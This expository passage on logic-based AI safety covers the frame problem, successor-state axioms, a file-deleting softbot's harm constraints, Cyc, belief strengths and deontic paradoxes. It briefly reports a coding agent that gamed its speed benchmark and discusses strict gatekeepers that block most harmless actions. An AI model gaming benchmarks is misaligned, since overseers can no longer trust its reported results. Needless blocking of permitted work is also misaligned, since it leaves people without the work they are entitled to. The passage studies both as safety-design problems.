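(Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(do(a, s))) → a = shoot

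So if the gun was not loaded before and is loaded now, someone loaded it. If it was loaded before and is not loaded now, someone fired it. The four statements together are equivalent to a single *successor-state axiom*:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot))

In general, write γ⁺ for the conditions under which an action makes fluent F true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which an action makes it false. Then

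F(do(a, s)) ↔ (γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)))

F holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held already and the action doesn't make it false. The designer must also check that no action makes a fluent both true and false at once. For the victim, the axiom is

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ (Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)))

Now the story ends correctly. The gun is loaded in S₁ because someone loaded it. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun is still loaded in S₂. The victim is alive in S₁ and S₂ because neither loading nor waiting is a shot. The last action is a shot from a loaded gun, so he is dead in S₃. The model in which the gun unloads itself is now ruled out because it breaks the axiom for Loaded.

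Reiter's method needs one axiom for each fluent and one for each action, stating when that action is possible. For the shooting story, that makes 5 axioms instead of up to 12 explicit frame axioms. For 100 actions and 50 fluents, it makes 150 instead of up to 10,000. Soutchanski doesn't count the axioms stating that differently named actions are different, such as load ≠ wait. There are 4,950 of these for 100 actions, but a program can generate them from a list of names, whereas writing a correct frame axiom requires knowledge of the domain.

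Reasoning can still be slow. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the problem of representing what stays the same from the *inferential* frame problem of working it out, and says successor-state axioms solve only the first. To find out whether the gun is loaded after a thousand waits, a straightforward prover applies the axiom for Loaded a thousand times. Thielscher instead writes axioms that update a description of the whole state, so that unchanged facts carry over together. A gatekeeper that must approve a robot's actions in real time needs a shortcut like this.

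Soutchanski describes the frame problem as solved "sometimes", because Reiter's basic method covers only simple, instantaneous actions that happen one at a time and have a definite outcome. It doesn't cover flipping a coin, for example. Researchers are still extending the method. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) gives a successor-state axiom for what an agent knows when its actions can have several outcomes. Such an agent can know less after acting than before. If it knows a coin is heads up, flips it and doesn't look at the result, it no longer knows which side is up.

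### The assumption that every cause is on the list

Causal completeness is a closed-world assumption about causes. It assumes that if the axioms contain no action that changes a fluent, nothing changes it. Schubert (1990) acknowledges this in the subtitle of *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, which limits his method to "Worlds with Fully Specified Actions". His opening example is a room in which a man, a robot and a cat are the only potential agents.

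This is the weak point of a safety proof. Suppose a robot has to test the trigger of an unloaded gun while a technician stands in front of the barrel. It plans to wait a minute and then pull the trigger. The successor-state axiom implies that the gun is still unloaded after the wait, because waiting does not load it, and the axiom for Alive then implies that the technician survives. The gatekeeper therefore approves the test. If a colleague loads the gun during that minute, the robot kills the technician even though the proof contains no mistake.

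The designer could include the colleague's actions in the formal language. A safety proof would then have to cover everything the colleague might do, including loading the gun, so no such proof exists and the gatekeeper blocks the test. This is the right result, and proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI apply the same idea with models that deliberately allow more than the real system can do. But this approach only works for people and causes that somebody has thought to include. If the model includes the colleague but not a faulty heater that can set off a cartridge, its proofs still don't cover the heater.

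The gap is also harder to see than it was with circumscription, because Reiter's axiom is an ordinary premise rather than an explicitly provisional default. If someone reports that the gun unloaded itself, the designer has to rewrite the axiom. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a real proof, as long as whoever relies on the proof knows that it depends on the list.

### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

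Many effects of an action are indirect. When someone walks into a room, for example, their shirt enters the room too. The *ramification problem* is how to represent such effects without listing them all. A standard example is a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase, even though opening the suitcase is not a separate action.

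In Reiter's basic method, designers have to work out such consequences in advance and write them into the effect axioms. Soutchanski calls this a strong assumption. This is easy for the suitcase, because the axiom for "the suitcase is open" can mention both locks. But if a designer forgets to include them and separately states that the suitcase is open whenever both locks are, the result is a contradiction, because the successor-state axiom implies that the suitcase is still closed while the rule about the locks implies that it is open. The gatekeeper could then approve any action, as with the office robot's conflicting duties. A consistency check can catch this error, but only if the designer has written down the rule about the locks.

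Many accidents are indirect effects of an action. A robot that moves a hospital bed also moves the patient in it and pulls on any tube that connects the patient to a machine by the wall. If the robot's model describes only the bed's position, the robot can prove that it has met its specification for moving the bed even if it has pulled out the tube.

McCarthy used a rowboat to illustrate the *qualification problem*, the endless list of conditions for an action to succeed. To cross a river by rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. He also discussed a rule with just as many exceptions, that turning the ignition key starts a car.

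Reiter's method again treats the list as complete. In Soutchanski's lecture, an action is possible if and only if the stated preconditions hold, and he says the approach ignores all the "minor" qualifications. Nonmonotonic logics are more flexible because a designer can keep the rule about the ignition key and add exceptions later. But plain default logic doesn't let one default override another, and adding priorities makes the logic considerably more complicated.

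According to the encyclopedia, researchers have paid relatively little attention to what happens when an action fails. In one standard treatment, you can "spend" a million dollars at any time, and if you don't have the money, the axioms guarantee no particular effect. The formalism also does not distinguish between an action nobody could attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, and one a person could attempt but would probably fail at. This is a serious omission for a robot that lifts patients. If its battery dies halfway through a lift, the patient is left in the air, and the proof that the patient ends up safely in the chair no longer applies. A safety proof therefore needs axioms for failed lifts as well as successful ones.

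### Dennett and Fodor on relevance

Philosophers applied the name "frame problem" to questions that extend beyond logical notation. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action.

The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, but it can keep its beliefs about the teapot and the temperature of the room. If there was a spoon in the cup, it also has to update its belief about where the spoon is. A robot with only a few beliefs could check them all every time it turns a motor, but one with as much knowledge as a person could not.

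Many AI programs handle this by updating only the facts known to have changed and leaving the rest alone, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast, but it fails to update the spoon. Fodor asked how the robot could ever know that it has finished updating, and compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Limiting the robot to relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf the cup was on is now clear. A programmer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because recognising a context means picking out its relevant features, which again depends on a wider context.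 Fodor added that nobody can limit in advance what could be relevant to the consequences of an action.

Defenders of classical AI reply that people also miss consequences, as beginners at chess do, and that a machine with limited time may reasonably stop early. Fodor answers that this doesn't settle where it should stop. Fast search doesn't solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that they are worth searching for.

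Fodor also attacked the idea that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logicians can express this in a single axiom, but the example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only if we describe the world with sensible properties. The encyclopedia's article on logic-based AI considers an older example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, more difficult. An object is *grue* if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. If "grue" is a fluent that stays the same by default, the logic allows green objects to turn blue on that date so that they remain grue. The article calls this example unrealistic because designers select a small set of important features, much as a statistician selects variables. However, its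 author knows of no systematic account of how to choose them.

### Whether the problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote both a book and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the narrow frame problem, considers it "more-or-less solved". He counts several solutions as adequate for logic-based research, even with complications such as simultaneous actions and indirect effects. He also argues that the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus do not apply if the aim is just to build useful programs, without human-level intelligence.

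Some writers go further and deny that the philosophers' problem has much to do with the original one. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophical objections "merely superficially related" to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on logic-based AI criticises the broad reading because it soon turns the frame problem into the problem of formalising all common sense, which is no longer connected to the logical discoveries. Dennett disagreed, admitting that he had borrowed the AI researchers' term but arguing that they had found a deep problem that generations of philosophers had overlooked.

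The narrow frame problem is no longer a good reason to reject a logic-based safety proposal. If the designer knows all the actions and their effects, they can use Reiter's axioms to state concisely what stays the same, and then reason with ordinary proofs. A robot arm inside a locked cage comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because the cage keeps out causes the designer didn't list, and an inspector can check the cage.

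Shanahan's defence is less reassuring for a system that works among people. A safety engineer may only want a useful program, but the program's guarantee still depends on a judgement about which fluents and causes to include. The designer has already made that judgement, perhaps years earlier, and the gatekeeper works with the resulting fixed list. Reiter's method therefore moves the wide frame problem from the machine to the people who write the axioms, who can also overlook something relevant, such as the spoon.

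### Help from language models

Language models can take over some of this work. A current model can easily suggest a spoon when asked what else might move when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, even though nobody wrote rules about when cutlery is relevant. This makes Fodor's pessimism about computers look overdone. It does not refute his argument as he meant it, because he and Dreyfus were criticising systems that reason over stored sentences, and a neural network may not work like that.

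Whether a language model's suggestions help a safety proof depends on whether they add causes or remove them. Suppose a closure axiom says that if a loaded gun is no longer loaded, someone fired it, and the model suggests adding "or someone took out the cartridge". A longer list of causes weakens the axiom, so the prover can derive nothing it couldn't derive before. A silly addition may stop the robot from doing something harmless, but it won't make the gatekeeper approve anything new, so asking a model for more causes is a low-risk precaution. Removing causes strengthens the axiom, and one wrong deletion can let the prover derive that a dangerous action is safe.

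The same reasoning applies when a language model speeds up the prover by selecting which premises to give it. This is harmless in classical logic, where the prover cannot prove more from fewer premises, but risky in a nonmonotonic logic. If the model drops the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the prover goes back to concluding that Tweety flies.

None of this proves that the list is complete, even if a language model suggests no further causes. The model learned from what people have written, so its blind spots may overlap with the designer's. It may also have goals other than completing the list. Krentsel and colleagues describe a coding agent that gamed its speed benchmark, and such an agent would be a poor choice for deciding which facts its own safety proof may leave out.

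A machine can also look for causes by experiment. The system in *Algebraic World Model* does this in puzzles, where it can correct a rule after a failed prediction and start again. This method is unsafe when the technician is in front of the gun, because the first failed prediction would be fatal.

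## Acting on incomplete knowledge, from a harm-avoiding agent to Cyc

Reiter's axioms describe how actions change the facts, but a prover also needs the right initial facts. In the shooting story, the axioms state that the victim is alive in S₀. Nobody can supply a complete initial description of a shared computer with thousands of files, or of a hospital ward that a robot has just entered. Some researchers respond by narrowing the task until the agent needs to know very little, while others try to write down what people know so that fewer facts are missing.

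### Asimov's First Law as a planning constraint

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, narrowed the task. One of their opening examples is a *softbot*, a software robot that types commands into a UNIX computer. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape first.

They considered making the agent prove that each action is harmless before carrying it out, as a gatekeeper would require. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. They also decided against a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world, because an agent searching for the best plan may have to examine every plan. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and respects two kinds of constraint.

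The stronger kind is *dont-disturb*. If C is some condition, dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false anywhere that it was true when the user gave the order. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. Then for every j, and for every way of filling in C's variables with particular things,

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

where ⊨ means that C is true in every situation that fits the description on the left.

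The weaker kind, *restore*, only requires C to be true again when the plan ends, unless the user's goal requires C to be false. An agent may uncompress mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. The user's orders take priority over restore but not over dont-disturb. So the agent will leave a mess if it has no other way to do what the user wants, but it won't delete the only copy of a protected file.

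Because dont-disturb compares the world with its starting state, the agent doesn't have to repair old violations. If the constraint protects the privacy of Gore's files and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. Dont-disturb constraints also never conflict, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. With ordinary rules about how the world must be, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules is consistent.

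The drawback is that inaction never counts as harm. Weld and Etzioni also discussed making agents protect people from themselves and others, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also saw that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

### Deleting one file

Suppose the user of the softbot sets this constraint:

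dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

For every f, either f is on tape or f is still a file on the disk. The user then asks the softbot to free some space, and its planner works as follows:

1. It considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the document paper.tex. The command's listed effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file.
2. It compares this effect with the constraint. Once paper.tex is no longer a file, the constraint holds only if paper.tex is on tape. The threat is therefore that paper.tex is not on tape.
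3. It tries to *disavow* the threat. This works if the effect was already true at the start, but paper.tex exists.
4. It tries to *confront* the threat. This works if the command has the harmful effect only under some condition that the agent can prevent, but rm always deletes the file.
5. It can *evade* the threat by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
6. Otherwise it *refuses* to use the command and looks for another way to free space.

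The comparison in step 2 is fast, with a running time that grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Searching for a safe plan can still take a long time, and the planner may never stop if no safe plan exists, but any plan it produces satisfies the constraint.

This guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. Each action description must also list everything the action changes, including indirect effects, as in Reiter's basic method.

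The constraint can also fail to express what the user wanted. Suppose the softbot has a command that empties a file without deleting it. Emptying paper.tex would free the space and destroy the text, but the constraint would still hold because a file with that name would remain on the disk. A second constraint on the contents of files would prevent this if the user thought of it. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation of harm. They thought the most important question was how to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

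### Complete knowledge of one directory

Two of the planner's steps depend on knowing which files exist and which are on tape, but a real softbot starts without this information. Under the closed-world assumption, it would treat every unlisted file as nonexistent, which is wrong for a disk it has never examined. If it instead treats everything unlisted as unknown, it can never conclude that it has protected all the files in a directory, because there might be one it doesn't know about.

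Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, observed that some actions provide complete information about a small part of the world, which they called *local closed-world information* (LCW). For example, the UNIX command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If the softbot runs it on /tex and sees only paper.tex and proofs.tex, it knows that the directory contains no other files.

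Their planner, XII, keeps two databases. One contains facts. The other contains statements about where the first is complete, such as LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), which means that if any file f is in /tex, the first database says so. A fact that is missing from the first database is false if an LCW statement covers it, and unknown otherwise:

| Question | Listed as a fact? | Covered by an LCW statement? | Answer |
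|---|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | Yes | Yes | True |
| Is notes.tex in /tex? | No | Yes | False |
| Is notes.tex in /papers? | No | No | Unknown |

The softbot can lose this knowledge through its own actions. If it knows the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves a new file into the directory, it may not know the new file's length. Moving a file out causes no such problem, since the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files. XII tracks these changes and can plan another observation to fill the gap.

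Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on searching for and moving files, with and without LCW. On a set of 22 problems, 13 of which had a solution, the softbot with LCW executed 55 steps and took 109 seconds of computing time. Without LCW, it executed 724 steps, took 966 seconds, and failed to finish eight problems within the limit of 100 seconds each. Much of the extra work came from rechecking things it had already seen. In a typical file search, it repeated the "ls" command 16 times. The experiment measured efficiency and did not test whether LCW prevents harm.

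LCW is safer than the closed-world assumption because the agent has a reason for each claim that nothing else exists, but that reason can become outdated. XII assumes that no unseen outside event will make its information wrong, much as a successor-state axiom assumes that its list of causes is complete. Suppose the softbot lists /tex, confirms that both files are on tape, and then deletes everything in the directory. If a colleague saves a new chapter there between the listing and the deletion, the chapter is lost. The softbot partly allowed for this by giving its beliefs expiry times, but those times are only estimates of how quickly the world changes.

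Later researchers made this kind of reasoning more powerful. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, gave an inference method that is sound, complete and tractable, and noted that most realistic robots cannot assume complete information. The planning system in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* handles domains where the set of objects is unknown or infinite, though its actions must have definite effects. These methods let an agent efficiently work out what follows from partial knowledge, but they can't supply a fact the agent has no way of observing.

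### Paralysis or a lost guarantee

Suppose the tape drive is busy, the softbot doesn't know whether paper.tex is on tape, and its gatekeeper has to decide whether to allow deleting the file. A strict gatekeeper allows only actions it can prove harmless, so it blocks the deletion. A permissive gatekeeper allows any action it cannot prove harmful, so it lets the deletion go ahead. The two differ only when the backup status is unknown.

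The strict gatekeeper keeps the guarantee but can leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Suppose that proving a typical action harmless requires 20 facts, and that the agent knows each one independently 95% of the time. It then knows all 20 only about 36% of the time, so the strict gatekeeper blocks nearly two thirds of harmless actions. The problem is worse in an open world, because the relevant facts include the absence of things nobody has listed. The permissive gatekeeper keeps the agent useful, but it approves actions only on the basis that nobody has recorded a reason to object.

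Designers can make this choice without noticing, because the same closed-world assumption can make an agent cautious or reckless depending on what the database lists. If it lists the files that are on tape, an unlisted file counts as not backed up and the agent won't delete it. If it lists the files that are precious, an unlisted file counts as worthless and the agent may delete it.

Looking for the missing fact is often the best response. For example, the softbot could read the tape's catalogue before deciding. But observation takes time, and the action that provides the information may be dangerous. Golden and colleagues cite Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which the hero can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, so a strict gatekeeper would never let him open either one.

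An agent can also ask a person, as the hospital robots do when their prover reaches no verdict. This works if such questions are rare, but if they come up for two thirds of all actions, the person makes most of the safety decisions. When waiting is harmful, a rule that defaults to doing nothing doesn't settle what the agent should do. This leads to the problem of duties that depend on what an agent knows.

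### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took the opposite approach to missing knowledge. He started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium founded by American companies, and continued it from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. Cyc is named after "encyclopedia", but it mainly covers what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as the fact that every vertebrate has a mother and that the mother is a female animal.

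Employees wrote most of these statements by hand in CycL, a formal language that extends first-order logic. An inference engine with many specialised modules derives consequences from the statements, giving priority to modules that can make progress on part of a problem.

Even simple statements have exceptions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) consider the rule that every person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. If the rule had no exceptions, there would already have been infinitely many people. They say that almost everything we know is true only by default. Their few examples of knowledge that holds without exception include the sums of whole numbers, the spelling of "misspell" and the present rules of chess.

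Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called *microtheories*. Each must be free of outright contradictions, but two microtheories may contradict each other. For example, a microtheory about football matches can include the rule that people show approval by standing up and cheering, while one about classrooms includes its negation. Separating the contexts prevents a contradiction between them from letting the prover derive any statement. But a person or program has to choose the right context for each question, and Dreyfus expected this choice to lead to a regress.

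Microtheories could be useful for safety. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to have an explicit ethical code that everyone it affects can inspect. Since people will never fully agree on such a code, Lenat and Marcus propose many microtheories, or contexts, that inherit general principles and add their own revisions. A hospital could then permit a doctor to cause pain when resetting a dislocated shoulder, while keeping the general rule against hurting people.

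Cyc contained about a million hand-written axioms in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017, using some 1.5 million terms. By 2002 it had reportedly taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. Lycos used it to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended, but stopped in 2001. Other applications included a tool for assessing the security of computer networks, a database about terrorism, and a program that helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic ask questions about heart and chest surgery. Most of these uses were in restricted subjects where a smaller, specialised database might also have worked.

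Outsiders have found Cyc hard to judge. Davis (2017) reports in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* that no published evaluation describes what common sense Cyc contains or which inferences it can make. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called the project a "catastrophic failure" because of its endless need for data and its inability to develop on its own. This seems too harsh for a system that had paying users, but nobody can refute it without better evidence.

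A safety case would need that evidence. One of the original arguments for logic was that outsiders can read a machine's knowledge and correct it, but Cycorp keeps its full system private. It used to offer a free extract, OpenCyc, which was mostly statements about what kinds of things there are. It withdrew OpenCyc around 2017, saying that people mistook it for all of Cyc. Size doesn't prove completeness either, because even 24.5 million axioms can leave out a danger.

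### Which parts of common sense have been formalised

Davis's survey gives a broader picture than any single project. He takes common sense to be roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows, excluding what schools teach. To show how much this covers, he uses a short account of the 1911 theft of the Mona Lisa and a textbook passage on how new species arise. He does not claim that anyone can represent all the knowledge needed to understand the two texts.

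| Subject | What a reader has to understand | State of formalisation in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The theft happened between Sunday evening and Tuesday morning | Close to solved |
| Space | The painting is now outside the Louvre | Considerable work, much unknown |
| Physics | A painting can't leave a wall by itself | Considerable work, much unknown |
| Everyday psychology | The curators don't know where it is and hope to recover it | Considerable work, much unknown |
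| Biology | Animals have to come close together to breed | Little known |
| Social institutions | A museum can own a painting | Little known |

Time matters most for stating the effects of actions, so this table is consistent with the progress on the narrow frame problem. But a rule against harm also requires the other subjects in the table. Whether deleting paper.tex is harmful depends on who owns it, what its author wants, and whether she could write it again. Weld and Etzioni avoided these questions by replacing "irreplaceable" with "not written to tape".

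Physical common sense can also be surprisingly difficult. Davis describes a waiter robot that should not serve a guest a drink in a glass that is broken or dirty, or that has soap or a cockroach in it. A designer could add all four conditions to the specification, but they come from a general understanding of what people drink and why, and that understanding also rules out a glass that smells of petrol.

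Everyday psychology poses a different difficulty, because the usual logics of knowledge assume that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. That assumption is acceptable for a perfect card player, but not for a patient reading a warning. A robot using such a logic could prove that a visitor "knows" a door is about to close merely because the visitor could deduce it from a flashing light and the notice on the wall. Davis calls the gap between the theories we have and the ones we need "enormous".

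Davis suspected that researchers had formalised only a tiny fraction of common sense, and he noted that most successful AI applications avoided using it. The second observation is out of date, because language models now answer many everyday questions that defeated earlier programs. But they don't produce a checked set of axioms, and a prover needs axioms. Davis also argued that logic was still the only known adequate way to represent many kinds of commonsense knowledge.

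### Combining Cyc with language models

Lenat wanted to combine the two approaches, as did Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising pure deep learning. They argued that language models produce plausible but not necessarily correct text. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so such errors are weak evidence about current systems. Their argument about explanation has held up better. An inference engine can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each premise, and an auditor can check them one by one.

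In "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI: What LLMs Might Learn from Cyc," Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including deduction, explanation, knowledge of its own limits, and the ability to withdraw a conclusion. For critical uses, they want the system to tell people when it retracts an earlier answer.

Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that two of these abilities conflict. Inference is much too slow in a logic that can express anything we can say in English, so most symbolic systems use a simpler logic. They claim that Cyc overcame this and reasons in real time in higher-order logic, which can also make general statements about properties and relations. Lenat had run the project for almost four decades, and without a published evaluation, outsiders have little basis for checking the claim.

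They concluded that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine a language model with a formal reasoner. For example, the language model could translate a question and suggest missing facts, while the reasoner checks what follows from them. This makes missing facts easier to supply, but they remain uncertain.

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and Marcus finished the paper. Others have continued the idea without Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds two abilities to the original 16. It describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that being closed may explain Cyc's lukewarm reception outside Cycorp. It proposes *goal-directed* reasoning instead, in which a program starts from the question and works backwards to the facts it needs. An open reasoner of this kind is easier to inspect, but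 its users have to provide the knowledge that Cycorp spent decades writing down.

### Degrees of belief

A gatekeeper that may only answer "proved" or "not proved" has to treat a well-supported belief in the same way as a wild guess. The laboratory behind the hospital robots tried to fix this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, add five levels of belief to a simplified version of their calculus, following the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. They hoped that ordinary users would understand such levels more easily than raw probabilities. Each level depends on which attitude towards a statement φ is more reasonable, where *withholding* means believing neither φ nor its opposite:

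1. *Acceptable*: withholding is not more reasonable than believing φ.
2. *Some presumption in favour*: believing φ is more reasonable than believing not-φ.
3. *Beyond reasonable doubt*: believing φ is more reasonable than withholding.
4. *Evident*: φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and anything more reasonable to believe than φ is certain.
5. *Certain*: φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

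Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, so a computer could not use his scale. To decide which of two statements is more reasonable, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare their probabilities if both have them. If either lacks a probability but both can be proved, the one that is easier to prove is more reasonable. Otherwise, the more reasonable statement is the one the agent could prove with the smaller change to its existing premises. They call the system a work in progress, and they don't specify where the probabilities come from or how to measure the difficulty of a proof.

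The second test is questionable for safety. If cost means length, a conclusion drawn in one step from a poorly chosen default counts as more reasonable than one reached in fifty careful steps. The system also treats whatever an agent perceives as certain, so a mistaken perception gets the highest level of belief.

These levels change what a proof establishes. The original gatekeeper had to prove S, the statement that the action meets the specification. A gatekeeper using strength factors might instead prove B³(a, t, S), which means that S is beyond reasonable doubt for agent a at time t. A machine can check this proof as strictly as before, but B³(a, t, S) can be true while S is false. Someone also has to decide what level is high enough for each action, such as deleting a file or switching off a ventilator.

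When an agent combines several beliefs, the conclusion gets the strength of the weakest one, if their strength levels are not too far apart. This rule is sensible for short arguments but misleading for long ones. The *lottery paradox* is the standard example. We can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, yet we know that one will. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord resolve the paradox by giving the two contradictory conclusions different strengths.

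A gatekeeper may have no stronger opposite belief that would reveal a risk. Suppose the softbot wants to erase a disk with 1,000 files. For each file, it is beyond reasonable doubt that a copy is on tape, with a probability of 99.9%. The weakest-link rule then treats the belief that *all* the files are on tape as beyond reasonable doubt too. But if the backups fail independently, the probability that at least one file is missing from the tape is about 63%. In Guaranteed Safe AI and similar proposals, the verifier would calculate a bound on the probability of harm, which would expose this risk if the model's probabilities were right.

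## Conflicting and broken duties in deontic logic

An agent can know every relevant fact and still not know what to do. When Ben collapses in room 2, the office robot's rule about the defibrillator requires it to enter, and its rule about occupied rooms forbids it to. The robot cannot learn which duty to break by observing more.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic, where Op means "it ought to be the case that p". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give two axioms:

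- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. The proofs below depend on this rule, although it seems harmless because nobody can violate a logical truth.

Let e mean that the robot enters room 2. Its two duties are Oe and O¬e, a combination that D rules out. The robot's premises are therefore contradictory, so a classical prover can derive anything from them.

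Since real codes do contain conflicts, an obvious response is to drop D. But the remaining rules still let duties add up:

1. Oe and O¬e are the robot's duties.
2. O(e ∧ ¬e) follows by *aggregation*, the principle that if two things each ought to be the case, then both together ought to be. K and the rule about logical truths imply this principle.
3. (e ∧ ¬e) → q is a logical truth for any q, so O((e ∧ ¬e) → q).
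4. Oq follows from lines 2 and 3 by K.

Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. For example, q could be "the robot unplugs a ventilator." The damage is smaller than before, because the prover can no longer derive false facts, such as "room 2 is empty." But every action is now both obligatory and forbidden, so a gatekeeper can't use the code to decide which actions to allow.

Limiting aggregation to duties that an agent can fulfil together is not enough either. Van der Torre and Tan explain why using a puzzle named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If the robot ought to enter, then it also ought to enter or unplug the ventilator, O(e ∨ q). This weaker duty is compatible with O¬e, since the robot can fulfil both by staying out and unplugging the ventilator. Aggregation then gives O((e ∨ q) ∧ ¬e), which implies Oq, a duty to unplug the ventilator. Van der Torre and Tan block the argument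 by splitting the reasoning into two phases, in which a prover first combines compatible duties and then weakens the results, with no combining after that. Oe and O¬e can then both hold without implying Oq, but they still don't settle whether the robot should enter.

### Chisholm's puzzle

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* applies only once someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the examples of having to apologise if you have hurt a friend, or pay a fine if you return library books late. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles such duties badly. In his story, Jones's neighbours need help. Let g mean that Jones goes to help them, and t that he tells them he is coming.

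1. Og: Jones ought to go.
2. O(g → t): it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. ¬g → O¬t: if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. ¬g: he does not go.

These four statements seem consistent, and each adds something to the others. But the logic proves:

5. Og → Ot, from line 2 by K.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 6 and 7 together contradict D. Line 6 describes what Jones does if he does everything right, while line 7 depends on what he actually does. Standard deontic logic uses the same operator for both.

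The formulas for lines 2 and 3 have different shapes, although the English sentences are alike. Giving them the same shape removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 2 is g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. So does "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down". If line 3 is instead O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, and the only remaining duty about telling is Ot, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is on his way even though he stays at home.

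A robot that carries blood to an operating theatre could face the same problem as Jones. If its wheel jams and it still announces that it is coming, the surgeons will wait for blood that won't arrive. If its code instead produces a contradiction, a gatekeeper could approve any action after the first failure.

### Conditional obligation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the operator, the meaning of "if", or the treatment of agents or time. *Dyadic* deontic logic changes the operator, so that O(q/p) means "q ought to be the case, given p".

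Benzmüller and colleagues use a version called system E, from the logician Lennart Åqvist. It compares possible worlds by how good they are. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. For Jones, we can rank four worlds from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells his neighbours.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and says nothing.
4. He stays at home after saying he would come.

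He goes in the best world overall, and he tells them in the best world where he goes. He doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays at home. All three duties hold, and "tell them" no longer contradicts "don't tell them", because the second applies only if he stays at home.

The machine still has to condition on the right facts. System E includes the axiom O(p/p), since every best world where p holds is a world where p holds. Given that Jones stays at home, he therefore "ought" to stay at home. If he still has time to go, conditioning on his absence excuses him from a duty merely because he hasn't fulfilled it yet. Someone has to specify which facts are settled and which the agent can still change. For example, a robot may have to treat a jammed wheel as settled for the next hour, but it can still change its decision not to set off.

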